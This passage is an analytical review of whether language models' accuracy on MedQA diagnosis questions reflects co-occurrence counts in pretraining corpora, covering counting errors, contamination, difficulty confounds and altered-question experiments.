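Adding the counts doesn't help, because the largest count may come from the least informative finding. In RedPajama, "muscle weakness" accounts for about 90% of the co-occurrences between myasthenia gravis and the five phrases, but it hardly distinguishes the disease from polymyositis. The most useful phrase for telling them apart is "drooping eyelid", which accounts for less than 1%. A disease can have high counts with all the findings in a question and still be hard to distinguish from the other options.

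The other options also make the comparison harder. Exam writers choose wrong answers that share some of the patient's findings, so the text that links those findings to the right diagnosis often links them to a distractor too. Accuracy should depend on how far the right diagnosis's count exceeds the distractors' counts, and a high count does not guarantee a lead. Toronto competes with Ottawa in a similar way, but a trivia question does not list Toronto as an option.

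Exam questions also cover a narrower range of frequencies than TriviaQA questions. On TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B scored about 30 points higher on questions with a thousand times as many relevant documents, or roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. Licensing exams mostly test diseases that every doctor should know, and people write a lot about those. If the web covers the best-covered correct diagnoses in an exam only about ten times as well as the worst-covered, accuracy would differ by only about ten points between them, even if the TriviaQA trend held.

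Finally, a model can have learned every link and still fail to combine them, as Zhang and colleagues' models did on two-step questions. A model can also answer correctly when the direct link is rare in the corpus. If it has learned that myasthenia gravis makes muscles tire with use, it could identify the disease in a patient who struggles to hold up a newspaper, even if few pages mention myasthenia gravis and newspapers together. Failing to combine links lowers accuracy where counts are high, and inferring a rare link raises it where counts are low, so both weaken the relationship between counts and accuracy.

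Researchers could adapt Kandpal and colleagues' experiment to test whether co-occurrence affects accuracy in diagnosis. They could delete the documents that mention both myasthenia gravis and a drooping eyelid, retrain the model, and test it on cases in which the answer depends on the drooping eyelid. As a control, they could train another model after deleting the same number of documents that mention the disease but not the symptom. They would have to search for the medical term "ptosis" as well as "drooping eyelid", or the model could still learn to connect the symptom with the disease from the remaining documents.

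## What can go wrong in the counting?

Most of the errors in FBPR's counts probably make it score lower at picking diagnoses than it would with a more careful count of the same text. Two could raise its score, because GPT-4o may choose phrases that favour the right answer and the corpus may contain the exam questions themselves. Most errors also weaken the question-by-question link between the counts and a language model's success. Copied exam questions are the exception, because they could help both FBPR and the model on the same questions.

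### Synonyms

FBPR counts a finding only where a page uses the exact phrase that GPT-4o extracted. Jia and colleagues illustrate this limitation with three questions in which the right answer never appears near one of the extracted phrases. For each question, they asked GPT-4o for three synonyms of that phrase, counted all four wordings together, and recalculated the scores.

In the first question, a 72-year-old woman has a sudden throbbing headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 185/110. The right answer is hypertensive emergency, in which very high blood pressure is damaging organs. "Throbbing headache" never appears near "hypertensive emergency", and FBPR ranked the right answer fourth. Adding the terms "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache" moved it to first. It moved so far because FBPR heavily penalises a count of zero.

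The second question is about a 65-year-old man with a history of hypertension who wakes with slurred speech, weakness on his right side and a tongue that deviates to the left. The answer is Dejerine syndrome, a stroke in the lowest part of the brainstem. Neither "hypertension" nor "high blood pressure", "arterial hypertension" or "elevated blood pressure" co-occurred with Dejerine syndrome. The wrong options did gain co-occurrences, so the right answer kept its rank but fell further behind in score.

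The name of the disease may be part of the trouble. Doctors also call it medial medullary syndrome, but Jia and colleagues added synonyms only for the findings. Hypertension is a poor clue here anyway, because it raises the risk of stroke in general, and a stroke can cause all five of the brainstem syndromes listed as options. The tongue and the side of the weakness show where the damage is.

In the third question, a 50-year-old man smells burnt rubber when nothing is burning. He also has nosebleeds and a blocked nostril, which suggest a tumour in the nose. "Burnt rubber smell" does not appear near any of the five options and has no standard medical synonym. A researcher could search for "burning smell", which stays close to the patient's description, or for "olfactory hallucination", which leaves out what he smells. The second search would bring in pages about hallucinations in general,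 which could raise the counts for two wrong options, schizophrenia and hypnagogic hallucination (a hallucination while falling asleep).

Three hand-picked questions can't show how much synonyms would change accuracy across all 719. Missing synonyms probably lowers FBPR's score on balance, since it discards evidence. It also makes FBPR worse at predicting a model's answers. A model can learn that "pounding" and "throbbing" headaches are much the same, so some of its disagreements with FBPR may be due to missed synonyms.

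### Ambiguous phrases and negation

Exact matching also counts text about other conditions. "Neuroblastoma", one of the options in the burnt rubber question, probably means olfactory neuroblastoma, a rare tumour high in the nose, but most pages that mention neuroblastoma are about a childhood cancer that usually starts in the abdomen. A search for "Weber syndrome", one of the brainstem options, can match the end of "Sturge-Weber syndrome", an unrelated disorder. In their earlier study of abbreviations, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether a sample of pages used the term in the intended sense, but FBPR has no such step.

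A sentence that denies a link counts as much as one that states it. "Polymyositis does not cause a drooping eyelid" would add one to the count for polymyositis and "drooping eyelid". That count is only three in RedPajama, so such sentences could account for all of it. Ambiguity and negation both add noise, which tends to make the counts look less predictive of accuracy.

Findings the patient denies are harder to handle. Jia and colleagues tried a scoring rule that raises a disease's score for each mention of it that doesn't have the denied finding nearby. But the finding may be missing from the nearby text only because the page uses a synonym or mentions it elsewhere.

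"Drooping eyelid" appears near 347 of the 172,022 mentions of myasthenia gravis, or 0.2%. If a vignette said that the patient had no drooping eyelid, the rule would put the chance of that absence at 99.8% in myasthenia gravis, although most patients with the disease develop one. For polymyositis, it would put the chance at 99.995%. Because these figures are so close, the rule would treat the absence as almost no evidence against myasthenia gravis, whereas a doctor would give it some weight.

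### What counts as one co-occurrence

Infini-gram can search a huge corpus quickly because it stores a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last (Liu, Min and colleagues, *Infini-gram*, 2024). Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Counting how often two phrases appear near each other takes longer, because the program has to go through their occurrences and check how far apart they are.

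Jia and colleagues counted occurrences, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in their trivia study. An article that names myasthenia gravis forty times can therefore be counted many times. This is partly reasonable, since a model in training also has to predict the name each time it appears. But it gives long articles extra influence, and Jia and colleagues list it among their limitations.

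The width of the window matters too. Infini-gram's default is 100 tokens, and FBPR uses the maximum of 1,000. In a small example corpus on Infini-gram's documentation page *Python Package*, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" co-occur 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000. A wide window counts findings described a few paragraphs after the disease's name, but it also counts lists of unrelated diseases. Turney's synonym method did much better with a narrow window than with whole pages, so FBPR might improve with a narrower one, though clinical descriptions are more spread out than synonyms.

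Copied pages can also distort the counts. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that about half of RedPajama's documents have at least one exact duplicate in the corpus. The 66 co-occurrences of "myasthenia gravis" and "difficulty climbing stairs" could come from 66 authors or from a few articles that many websites copied. Copies make the counts a worse guide to which symptoms accompany which diagnoses. They matter less for predicting a model's behaviour if the model trained on the same copies, which is uncertain for LLaMA.

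### Estimated counts

For phrases that occur more than 500,000 times, Infini-gram takes a random sample of the occurrences and scales up to estimate the count. The documentation gives an example of the error this can cause, counting "this" near "that" in a small corpus, where the exact count is 480,107. The estimate was 982,128 with the default limit of 50,000, and 430,527, about 10% too low, with the limit of 500,000 that FBPR uses.

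In the myasthenia gravis question, only multiple sclerosis is common enough to trigger sampling on its own. It occurs more than 1.5 million times, roughly three times the limit. Its four non-zero co-occurrence counts (27,264, 10,611, 63 and 45) are all multiples of three, as you would expect if Infini-gram checked one mention in three and multiplied by three. The 63 co-occurrences with "drooping eyelid" would then represent 21 that the program found. An error of a few either way would not change the ranking.

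Sampling distorts the score more when the true count is very small. If a disease and a finding co-occur twice and the program checks a third of the mentions, it will miss both co-occurrences 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). The count then drops from two to zero, which lowers the disease's score by 7.6, more than the gap between first and second place in the myasthenia gravis question. According to Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, another documentation page, even a search for "birds" and "oil" might return zero for this reason.

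This may have happened with Dejerine syndrome. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" almost certainly occur far more than 500,000 times in either corpus, and "Dejerine syndrome" is rare, so a small sample of pages about hypertension could easily include none that mention the syndrome. If so, the right answer had zero co-occurrences because of how the program samples, and adding synonyms for hypertension would not reliably fix the count.

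Researchers can avoid the problem by running Infini-gram on their own machines, where they can set the limit as high as the hardware allows. The RedPajama index is 8.9 tebibytes and would cost a little under $1,000 to download at the listed transfer fee. Exact counts would probably help FBPR, mostly on questions that combine a very common phrase with a rare one.

### The model that picks the phrases

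FBPR first uses GPT-4o to turn a patient's story into short textbook phrases, which could make the counts look better than they are. For the woman who feels weak when brushing her hair, GPT-4o writes "muscle weakness", a phrase that is not in the vignette but is much more common on medical pages. Counting the patient's own words would produce fewer matches.

GPT-4o may also recognise the disease, or even the exam question, and choose phrases that fit the answer. Its predecessor, GPT-4, already did well on MedQA. Jia and colleagues say they avoided mentioning diagnosis in the prompt so that GPT-4o would not favour "diagnostic" features. But in the printed prompt they ask for the "most informative" clinical concepts, and the most informative findings in a vignette usually point to the disease.

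The prompt also lists "diagnosis" as a permitted type of concept. This probably means conditions the patient already has. For another vignette, GPT-4o listed "crohn disease", which is part of the patient's history. But GPT-4o could also list a disease it inferred from the vignette, since the prompt doesn't rule this out. Checking how often an extracted phrase matches an answer option would show whether this happens.

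The myasthenia gravis question is some evidence that GPT-4o did not strongly steer its choice of phrases toward the answer. It left out the findings a doctor would rely on most, and three of its five phrases were about weak muscles. A model picking phrases to reveal the answer should have included the omitted findings.

Jia and colleagues also repeated the extraction with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that scores lower than GPT-4o on MedQA. FBPR's accuracy on Dolma fell from 46.7% to 44.0% with five phrases, and from 45.1% to 43.4% with no limit on the number of phrases. The five-phrase result is still level with OLMo's 44.1%, so the near-tie does not depend on GPT-4o. The 2.7-point drop could be chance, or it could mean that an extractor with more medical knowledge picks more helpful phrases.

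Replacing the extractor with Qwen does not rule out help from the extractor, because Qwen also knows a lot of medicine and may also have seen MedQA in training. A stronger test would choose phrases from the vignette at random. The drop in accuracy would show how much the extractor's choice of phrases contributes, though some of that contribution comes just from telling symptoms apart from irrelevant details.

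### Whether the corpus matches the model

RedPajama only approximates LLaMA's training data, but the first version of *Counting Clues* described LLaMA 65B as pretrained on it. The revision is clearer about the difference, although one sentence in its introduction repeats the old claim. Elazar and colleagues also note that LLaMA was not trained on the exact version of the corpus they examined.

The mismatch should have little effect on how often FBPR picks the right diagnosis, since large web corpora contain many of the same medical associations. It matters more for predicting which questions LLaMA gets right, where it probably makes the counts look less predictive than they are. FBPR's correlation with LLaMA is slightly lower than with OLMo (0.13 against 0.17), but the difference is too small to attribute to the corpus. Researchers could learn more by comparing LLaMA's answers with counts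 from Dolma. If these counts predicted LLaMA's correct answers just as well, an exact match between model and corpus would matter little.

OLMo and Dolma are a closer match, but the Dolma index does not cover the text later used to train OLMo to follow instructions. Infini-gram now has indexes for the later OLMo 2 models that include this kind of text. The index for the 32-billion-parameter model has 4.6 trillion tokens. With it, researchers could compare a stronger model's answers with counts from nearly everything it was trained on.

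### Exam questions in the corpus

Because MedQA's questions come from public websites, the corpus may contain copies of them. Suppose it has a page with the myasthenia gravis question, its five options and an explanation. "Difficulty climbing stairs" is in the question word for word, so the page adds to the phrase's co-occurrence count with each of the five diseases. It may add most for myasthenia gravis, because that name is repeated in the explanation.

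One more page can matter a lot for a phrase that appears near none of the options elsewhere, though it hardly changes a count that is already 66. If the page adds four co-occurrences for the right answer and one for each of the others, the right answer gains a lead of log 4, or about 1.4. In the question about the girl with early puberty, the right answer lost by only 1.76.

A model that trained on the same page might have memorized the answer. FBPR and the model would then tend to get the same questions right, even if the model didn't use general associations. Contamination therefore makes the counts look better in both respects. It cannot have created much overlap here, because the correlations are so weak.

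MedQA questions could be in either corpus even though, according to the revision of *Counting Clues*, MedQA is not a documented data source for either one. The documentation for a web corpus lists broad sources such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), each of which covers a vast number of sites. A page from Medbullets or Lecturio could be in the archive even if MedQA is not listed. Questions could also have entered through research papers, since Jin and colleagues print several in full in the paper that introduced MedQA.

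FBPR's own counts can help rule out word-for-word copies of some questions in RedPajama. The vignette about the woman with double vision contains the exact phrase "diminished motor strength", which never co-occurs with any of the five diseases in RedPajama. A page with the question and its options would have produced at least one co-occurrence for each disease. RedPajama therefore almost certainly has no complete, word-for-word copy of this question, although it could have a reworded one. The same reasoning applies to the question about the throbbing headache, but Jia and colleagues chose that question because it had a zero count, so we can't generalize from it to the rest.

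### Published searches for benchmark text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several open corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, 13.2% of the sampled questions were dirty in the Pile and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline, a newer and larger web corpus. Of all the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

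MedQA was not among the 24 benchmarks. The test might also miss copies of its long vignettes more easily than copies of short questions, because a website can change the patient's age or reword a symptom. In a 100-word question, changing three widely spaced words would stop about a quarter of the pieces from matching and bring the question below the 80% threshold. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can miss copies with small differences.

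Searches for MedQA text in other settings have found little. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that no passage in MedFineWeb, a training set selected for similarity to medical benchmarks, was an exact copy of a question from MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA (a benchmark about research abstracts). A search for shared runs of 20 words flagged 22 passages, about 0.0018% of the total, but on inspection these shared only stock biomedical phrases. This is fairly reassuring about the text the passages were selected from, because selecting for similarity should have favoured copies.

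*MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, reports a contamination rate of 0.24% for MedQA, which is about three of the 1,273 test questions. Removing the flagged questions changed the best MedPsy model's score from 84.39 to 84.36, but removing so few could not have changed it much. The stable score therefore adds no evidence about contamination beyond the rate itself, which may be too low if the search missed reworded copies.

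Researchers can also test models directly for memorised questions. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), models had to guess a hidden answer option. On MedQA, GPT-4 succeeded 5.6% of the time and Llama 3 succeeded 3.1% of the time. These low rates suggest that the models had not memorised many questions word for word, but they don't show which pages are in Dolma or RedPajama.

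Soldaini and colleagues checked Dolma itself for the test sets of many language benchmarks. A check of test sets would not cover the 719 questions in *Counting Clues*, which come from MedQA's training split. So none of these searches shows how many of the 719 questions are in either corpus.

### Recounting without the matching pages

Infini-gram makes it practical to check whether MedQA questions appear in the web text. An average question has 117 tokens and so contains 105 overlapping runs of 13 tokens. Searching for every run in all 719 questions means about 75,000 searches, which would take roughly 25 minutes at 20 milliseconds each. Infini-gram can then retrieve the matching pages for someone to check whether they contain the question or only a stock phrase.

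The rule for flagging a page affects how many copies of test questions are found. Liu and colleagues, who built Infini-gram, removed a page from RedPajama if at least 80% of the page's 13-token runs also occurred in their test data. This works when the test data consist of whole documents, as theirs did. It would miss most copies of exam questions, because a complete MedQA question accounts for only about 11% of the runs on a 1,000-token page. For MedQA, it is better to measure how much of the question appears on the page, as Xu and colleagues do.

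Researchers can remove the flagged pages from the counts without rebuilding the index. Liu and colleagues explain that counts from a smaller index can be subtracted from those of a larger one. Researchers could therefore index only the flagged pages, count each disease and each disease-finding pair there, subtract those counts from the originals, and recalculate the FBPR scores. The subtraction is reliable only if the original counts are exact, because the sampling error in an estimated count could easily be larger than the number subtracted.

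Subtracting pages changes FBPR's counts but not what the model has already learned. The best available comparison for the model is its accuracy on questions with and without matching pages. These two groups may also differ in difficulty, since websites may copy classic cases more often than obscure ones. Using questions first published after the corpus was collected would avoid the problem of matching pages for both methods.

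## What can the counts show about memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning?

The counts show that a program can answer a good share of MedQA's diagnosis questions by word association alone. They are only weak evidence that OLMo and LLaMA answer the questions that way, and they cannot show whether either model reasons.

### From equal scores to "it only matches patterns"

Three claims need separate evidence: that counting words can partly solve the benchmark, that OLMo uses similar associations, and that OLMo does not reason about the patient. FBPR only counts words and scores about as well as OLMo, which supports the first claim but does not establish the other two.

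There is strong evidence that counting can partly solve the benchmark, since FBPR scores 46.7% and guessing scores 20%. But some of FBPR's right answers may be luck. A method that reliably answered only a third of the questions and chose at random on the rest would also score about 47%.

Equal scores do not show that the model uses similar associations, because two methods can earn the same score by answering different questions correctly. Both OLMo's right answers and its mistakes overlap only weakly with FBPR's. Studies of simple facts give better evidence that models learn such associations, including the experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the relevant documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small model is more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers are frequent in its training text as on questions whose answers are rare. *On Linear Representations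 and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how OLMo models encode relations such as the one between a company and its chief executive. The more often the two names co-occur in the training text, the closer to linear the model's internal encoding of the relation tends to be (correlation 0.82). The correlation is weaker for the frequency of either name alone (0.66 and 0.59). So co-occurrence probably also shapes what a model stores about diseases and symptoms, but these studies don't show how a model chooses between five diagnoses.

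The counts provide almost no evidence about whether the model reasons. A model that weighed the findings on every question, but did it badly, could also score 44%. The model's written explanations aren't conclusive either. Jia and colleagues print OLMo's reply to a question about a 70-year-old man with blood in his stool. OLMo answers "Diverticulosis", then cites his constipation, a positive blood test and an earlier colonoscopy that found no cancer. A language model writes its reply from start to finish, so this explanation came too late to influence the answer. OLMo may have used the same findings before it wrote anything, but the explanation doesn't prove that it did.

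Jia and colleagues write that word statistics "can account for a substantial portion of the benchmark performance". This is fair if it means counts could produce a similar score, but it does not establish how the models got theirs.

A similar dispute arose over sentence-pair datasets like MedNLI, where many researchers suspected that models learn to ignore one of the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, whose sentence pairs are based on photo captions, and on a related task. On SNLI, a model that saw one sentence scored 70% and a model that saw both scored 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the context in 600 examples that a simple method had labelled correctly, so that the right label changed.

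The model given the full input got about 73% of the rewritten SNLI pairs right and about 75% on the related task, while a classifier based on words and short phrases got 16% and 24%. The shortcut was available, but the full-input model mostly didn't rely on it. A wider follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes do rely on such shortcuts, and this varies with the task and the data. We therefore can't infer from a shortcut's strength whether a particular model uses it.

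### Why the result is still a problem for the benchmark

FBPR gets 336 of the 719 diagnosis questions right. On those 336, a model that weighed the findings and one that matched words would pick the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model did. If a hospital wants a model that can handle patients who don't fit the textbook, and has only a MedQA score to go on, it can't use these questions to confirm that the model reasons, even if the model did reason on them.

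The hospital also cannot simply drop the 336 questions and trust the other 383. FBPR fails on some of the 383 only because it misses synonyms, so a slightly better counting method would answer more of them correctly.

The problem extends beyond diagnosis questions. Thapa and colleagues (2025), cited by Jia and colleagues, classed about two-thirds of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks as mainly tests of knowledge. Models did worse on the questions that needed more reasoning. A model that recalls facts well can therefore get a good overall score on such a benchmark even if it reasons poorly.

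### Doctors use associations too

Associating findings with diseases is arguably a legitimate way to diagnose, and one that examiners intend candidates to use. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) helps develop the licensing exam that MedQA's English questions imitate. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) includes a sample question about a 32-year-old man who, after a respiratory infection, has had four days of worsening limb weakness and has no reflexes. The answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the wrong options include myasthenia gravis and polymyositis.

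NBME explains that the wrong options need not be wholly wrong. Experts would consider each of them somewhat likely, and should be able to rank all five options from least to most likely. FBPR is a crude version of the same task, because it ranks diagnoses by their association with the findings.

Doctors often answer such questions by recognising a pattern. In *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004) gave 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year medical students questions about digestive problems, then asked how they had reached each diagnosis. On the five-option questions, the specialists went almost directly to a diagnosis in 39 of 80 answers, and the students in 15 of 80. The students mostly checked the options one by one in 37 answers, compared with 5 for the specialists. In the remaining answers, both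 groups mainly worked through a mental scheme of possible causes.

Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, tested 22 internists on 32 real exam questions that asked for the most likely diagnosis. They estimated the chance of a right answer at about 60% when a physician recognised a pattern, 50% when the physician combined recognition with analysis, and 30% to 35% with analysis alone. These estimates appear to be calculated as if right and wrong answers were equally common, but the physicians averaged 13.6 right out of 32. Adjusting for this gives roughly 55%, 43% and 24%, respectively.

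Doctors probably turned to analysis when they didn't recognise the case, so these results don't mean that analysis makes them worse. Both studies also relied on doctors' own accounts of their thinking after the fact. Still, the studies show that pattern recognition is a poor reason to object to an answer. It matters more whether the model, like a good doctor, can use another approach when the pattern misleads.

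Text counts also partly reflect real medicine. People write about drooping eyelids and myasthenia gravis together because patients with the disease often have drooping eyelids. To test whether a model uses this link as a shortcut, researchers have to alter the question.

### Why counts and accuracy can rise together

Even if a model did much better on questions where the counts favour the right answer, it might not be using the associations between diagnoses and symptoms that the counts measure. Both the counts and the model's accuracy could depend on how typical the case is.

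The woman with double vision has a classic case of myasthenia gravis. Textbooks and patient leaflets often describe this presentation, which raises the counts. Examiners like it because it points clearly to one answer. Students know it well, so they find the question easy, and a model using any reasonable method would probably answer it correctly too. High counts would then accompany correct answers even if the model worked out the answer from how nerves and muscles function.

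Some evidence suggests that examiners prefer such cases. NBME's *Test-Item Writing* tells question writers to focus on common or potentially catastrophic problems and to avoid "tricky" questions. In *Pattern recognition as a concept for multiple-choice questions* (2014), Freiwald, Salimi and colleagues classified 1,750 questions from German licensing exams. Of these, 42% described a patient's case or a typical disease pattern, and 72% of those asked for the diagnosis.

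A simple calculation shows how far shared difficulty could go. Suppose half of the 719 questions are easy and half are hard. FBPR gets 67% of the easy ones and 26% of the hard ones, and OLMo gets 65% and 24%. Within each half, their results are completely unrelated. Both would then be right on

(0.67 × 0.65 + 0.26 × 0.24) / 2 ≈ 25%

of the questions, which matches the actual 24.8%. Difficulty alone could therefore explain the whole overlap between OLMo's right answers and FBPR's. The assumed gap of 41 points between easy and hard questions is large, but real exams do vary a lot. Durning and colleagues were able to choose some questions that over 70% of candidates had answered correctly and others that fewer than 20% had. With a smaller gap, difficulty would explain only part of the overlap.

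### The Polish exam

In *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2024) measured shared difficulty directly by testing 16 models on 874 five-option questions from Poland's medical licensing exam, which about 8,000 people take at each sitting. The exam centre publishes the results for every question, which MedQA does not provide, so they could compare models with people question by question.

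Seven of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were leading or recent at the time. For any two of these seven, the correlation between which questions they got right was 0.39 to 0.58. Each model's results also correlated with the average human score per question, at 0.20 to 0.29.

The human correlations are at least as high as FBPR's correlations with the two models it was compared with, OLMo (0.17) and LLaMA (0.13). Polish doctors don't use phrase counts from Dolma to answer exam questions, so a correlation of this size isn't evidence that a model relies on such counts. The comparison is rough, because the exams and models differ and because an average over thousands of people is a steadier measure than a single answer from FBPR.

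It is also uncertain how strongly a question's difficulty for humans predicts a model's success on it. Bean and colleagues report a second measure of difficulty, the average score of the top and bottom 27% of candidates, which should nearly equal the overall average. This measure's correlations with the models' results were only 0.09 to 0.13.

The models' results resemble one another more than they resemble people's, so human difficulty can't be the only thing the models share. Psychiatry was the candidates' worst subject, at 75.6%, but GPT-4o scored 86.9% on it. Candidates scored about 84% on the two legal subjects, which were among the weakest for most of the models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 52.2% on bioethics and medical law. Bean and colleagues suggest that the training text covers the laws of many countries, particularly the United States, while the exam asks about Polish law.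 Training text plausibly affected accuracy here, but they did not count anything in a corpus to check. Typical cases and uneven training text may both contribute to the correlations between models.

### What a score of 95% would rule out

FBPR's method could explain only part of a strong model's score. Suppose a model got 95% of the 719 questions right, about what the best models score on MedQA's test questions. It would miss 36, while FBPR on Dolma misses 383. Even if all 36 were among those 383, the model would still answer 347 (91%) of the questions that FBPR misses.

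If the model's accuracy is A and FBPR's is F, the model's accuracy on the questions FBPR misses is at least (A − F) / (1 − F), or zero if that is negative.

| Model's accuracy on all 719 questions | Lowest possible accuracy on the 383 that FBPR misses |
|---|---|
| 44.1% (OLMo) | 0% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 91% |

A model that always copied FBPR's first choice would get none of the 383 questions right, so this counter could not explain a score of 95%. The same argument does not apply to OLMo's score, because a model with that score could have got all 383 wrong. OLMo got about 36% of them right.

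The limit applies only to this counter. A model may have learned associations that FBPR can't use, such as the link between myasthenia gravis and weakness that goes away with rest, which GPT-4o left out of its five phrases. It may treat "pounding headache" and "throbbing headache" as the same symptom, or have learned that a hormone-producing tumour explains early body hair. A counter that included all these associations might score 90%, and the model's lowest possible accuracy on the questions the counter missed would then be only 50%.

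The limit doesn't rule out memorisation of specific questions either. The 719 questions come from MedQA's public training set, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that followed the counts on the 336 questions FBPR gets right and had memorised the answers to 347 others would score 95%.

### A better test

Researchers could learn more from M, the right answer's FBPR score minus that of its strongest rival. M is 4.47 for the myasthenia gravis question and −1.76 for the question about the girl with early puberty, where the counts favour a wrong answer. A logistic regression would then estimate p, the model's chance of answering correctly:

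log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁M + b₂H + b₃F + b₄K

Here H is the share of people who get the question right, F is the logarithm of how often the right diagnosis occurs in the corpus, and K is the share of the question's text that appears together on some page of the corpus. The coefficient b₁ describes how the model's success changes with M among questions with the same H, F and K. If b₁ were 0.1 and the model had a 40% chance on the early puberty question, it would have a 55% chance on the myasthenia gravis question, other things being equal. If M stopped predicting success once the researchers added H, the common cause would be the better explanation.

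A single zero count can change M by seven or more, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with a larger smoothing constant to check that the result doesn't depend on a few missing phrases. They also shouldn't expect a large effect. With 719 questions, they would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about three-quarters of the time, and less often if M is closely related to the control variables.

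Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, did a similar analysis on general benchmarks. They scored questions by how much their likelihood varied between models trained on web pages from different years. By the end of training, six other models scored 7.3 points higher on the questions that varied most than on those that varied least, on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The gap fell to 3.7 points after adjusting for a basic measure of difficulty, and to 1.4 after also adjusting for how well the yearly models answered each question. An unadjusted link between counts and accuracy could shrink just as much after similar adjustments.

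They also took a sample of the training text of the OLMo version that Jia and colleagues tested, and counted short phrases ending in each right answer. These counts explained only about 2% of the variation in how much OLMo's preference for the right answer over the strongest distractor grew during training. Like FBPR's counts, they miss rewordings, so the text's influence may be larger.

Adjusting for human difficulty may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Durning and colleagues suggest that a question is hard mainly for people who have rarely met that kind of case, and doctors and models may both learn common presentations through repeated exposure. The researchers should therefore report b₁ with and without H. The Polish exam would be a good test because it has human results for each question, though only its diagnosis questions would suit FBPR.

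The Polish data also include the share of candidates who chose each wrong option. This would help with the most revealing questions, those where the counts favour a particular wrong answer. In the early puberty question, FBPR chooses congenital adrenal hyperplasia. A model's identical mistake may reflect co-occurrence in the text, or the option may simply be plausible, as it would be to many students. On the Polish questions, researchers could check whether models choose the option favoured by the counts more often than people's choices would predict. If they do so across many questions, the common cause becomes a much less likely explanation, because difficulty alone would not explain why models favour that particular wrong answer.

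The final step would be to change the training text. Researchers could further train two copies of an open model on medical pages. In the first copy's pages, "pubic hair" would appear more often near "congenital adrenal hyperplasia", without any new statement that one causes the other. In the second copy's pages, both phrases would be just as frequent but further apart. If only the first copy became more likely to choose congenital adrenal hyperplasia for the girl with the ovarian mass, co-occurrence would be the cause. That would show the model uses such associations even when they lead to a wrong answer. It could still reason well on other questions.

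## What happens when the question is altered or the answer is removed?

Most models lose accuracy when researchers alter medical questions, and some lose a lot. But removing a cue usually changes something else too, such as the question's difficulty, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a model relied on the cue.

### Why alter a question

A link between counts and accuracy may only reflect how typical a case is, and the link is weak for the models in *Counting Clues*. An experimenter can avoid the problem of typicality by changing only one part of a question and using the original as the control, since the patient and most of the text stay the same. If the woman's eyelid still droops but her other findings now point to another disease, a model that relies on the eyelid alone will get the altered question wrong.

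Results on altered questions are mainly evidence about whether a model uses associations. Whether counting co-occurrences can solve the benchmark and whether the model reasons are separate issues. The results also don't show where a model learned an association, because none of the experiments described here counted anything in a model's training text.

### An organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ called the Glianorex so that no model could have been trained on text about it. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in total. They also translated the questions into French. FBPR would have had almost no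 co-occurrences to count, since no web page linked any symptom to a Glianorex disease.

Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8%. Two physicians tried 100 of the English questions and each scored 27%, about the same as guessing. To reach 64%, a model would have to work out about half the answers and guess the rest.

Further tests on DeepSeek-V3 suggest how a model can answer questions about invented medicine. It scored 46.5% with only the options and 70.1% with the full question. The options alone provided many clues, and adding the question raised the score by about 24 points even though the medicine was invented. In its written explanations, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes favoured an option because it was more specific than the others or looked like a typical right answer in an exam. It also drew on real medicine, for example by assuming that an invented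 autoimmune disease had the same genetic risk factors as real ones. Sometimes it made up facts about the Glianorex.

Picking the most specific option is a shortcut that fails when an examiner writes a detailed wrong answer. Applying knowledge of real autoimmune diseases is more defensible, since a doctor faced with an unfamiliar disease might do the same. The physicians said they mostly had to guess because so many questions depended on invented terms.

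A serious weakness of the experiment is that language models wrote the questions. These models may word correct answers in a recognisable way, and other models trained on similar text may detect the pattern. Griot and colleagues took some precautions, such as using two different models to write the questions and shuffling the options. They also argue that the remaining biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how badly the physicians did. That argument is weak, because people may well miss a stylistic pattern that a language model would detect.

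Models that did well on the Glianorex questions also tended to do well on MedQA, with one score accounting for about 60% of the variation in the other. Griot and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical benchmarks. But stronger models are better at most things, including drawing sensible inferences from real medicine, so the correlation would probably appear even if pattern recognition explained none of that progress.

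### Answering without the question

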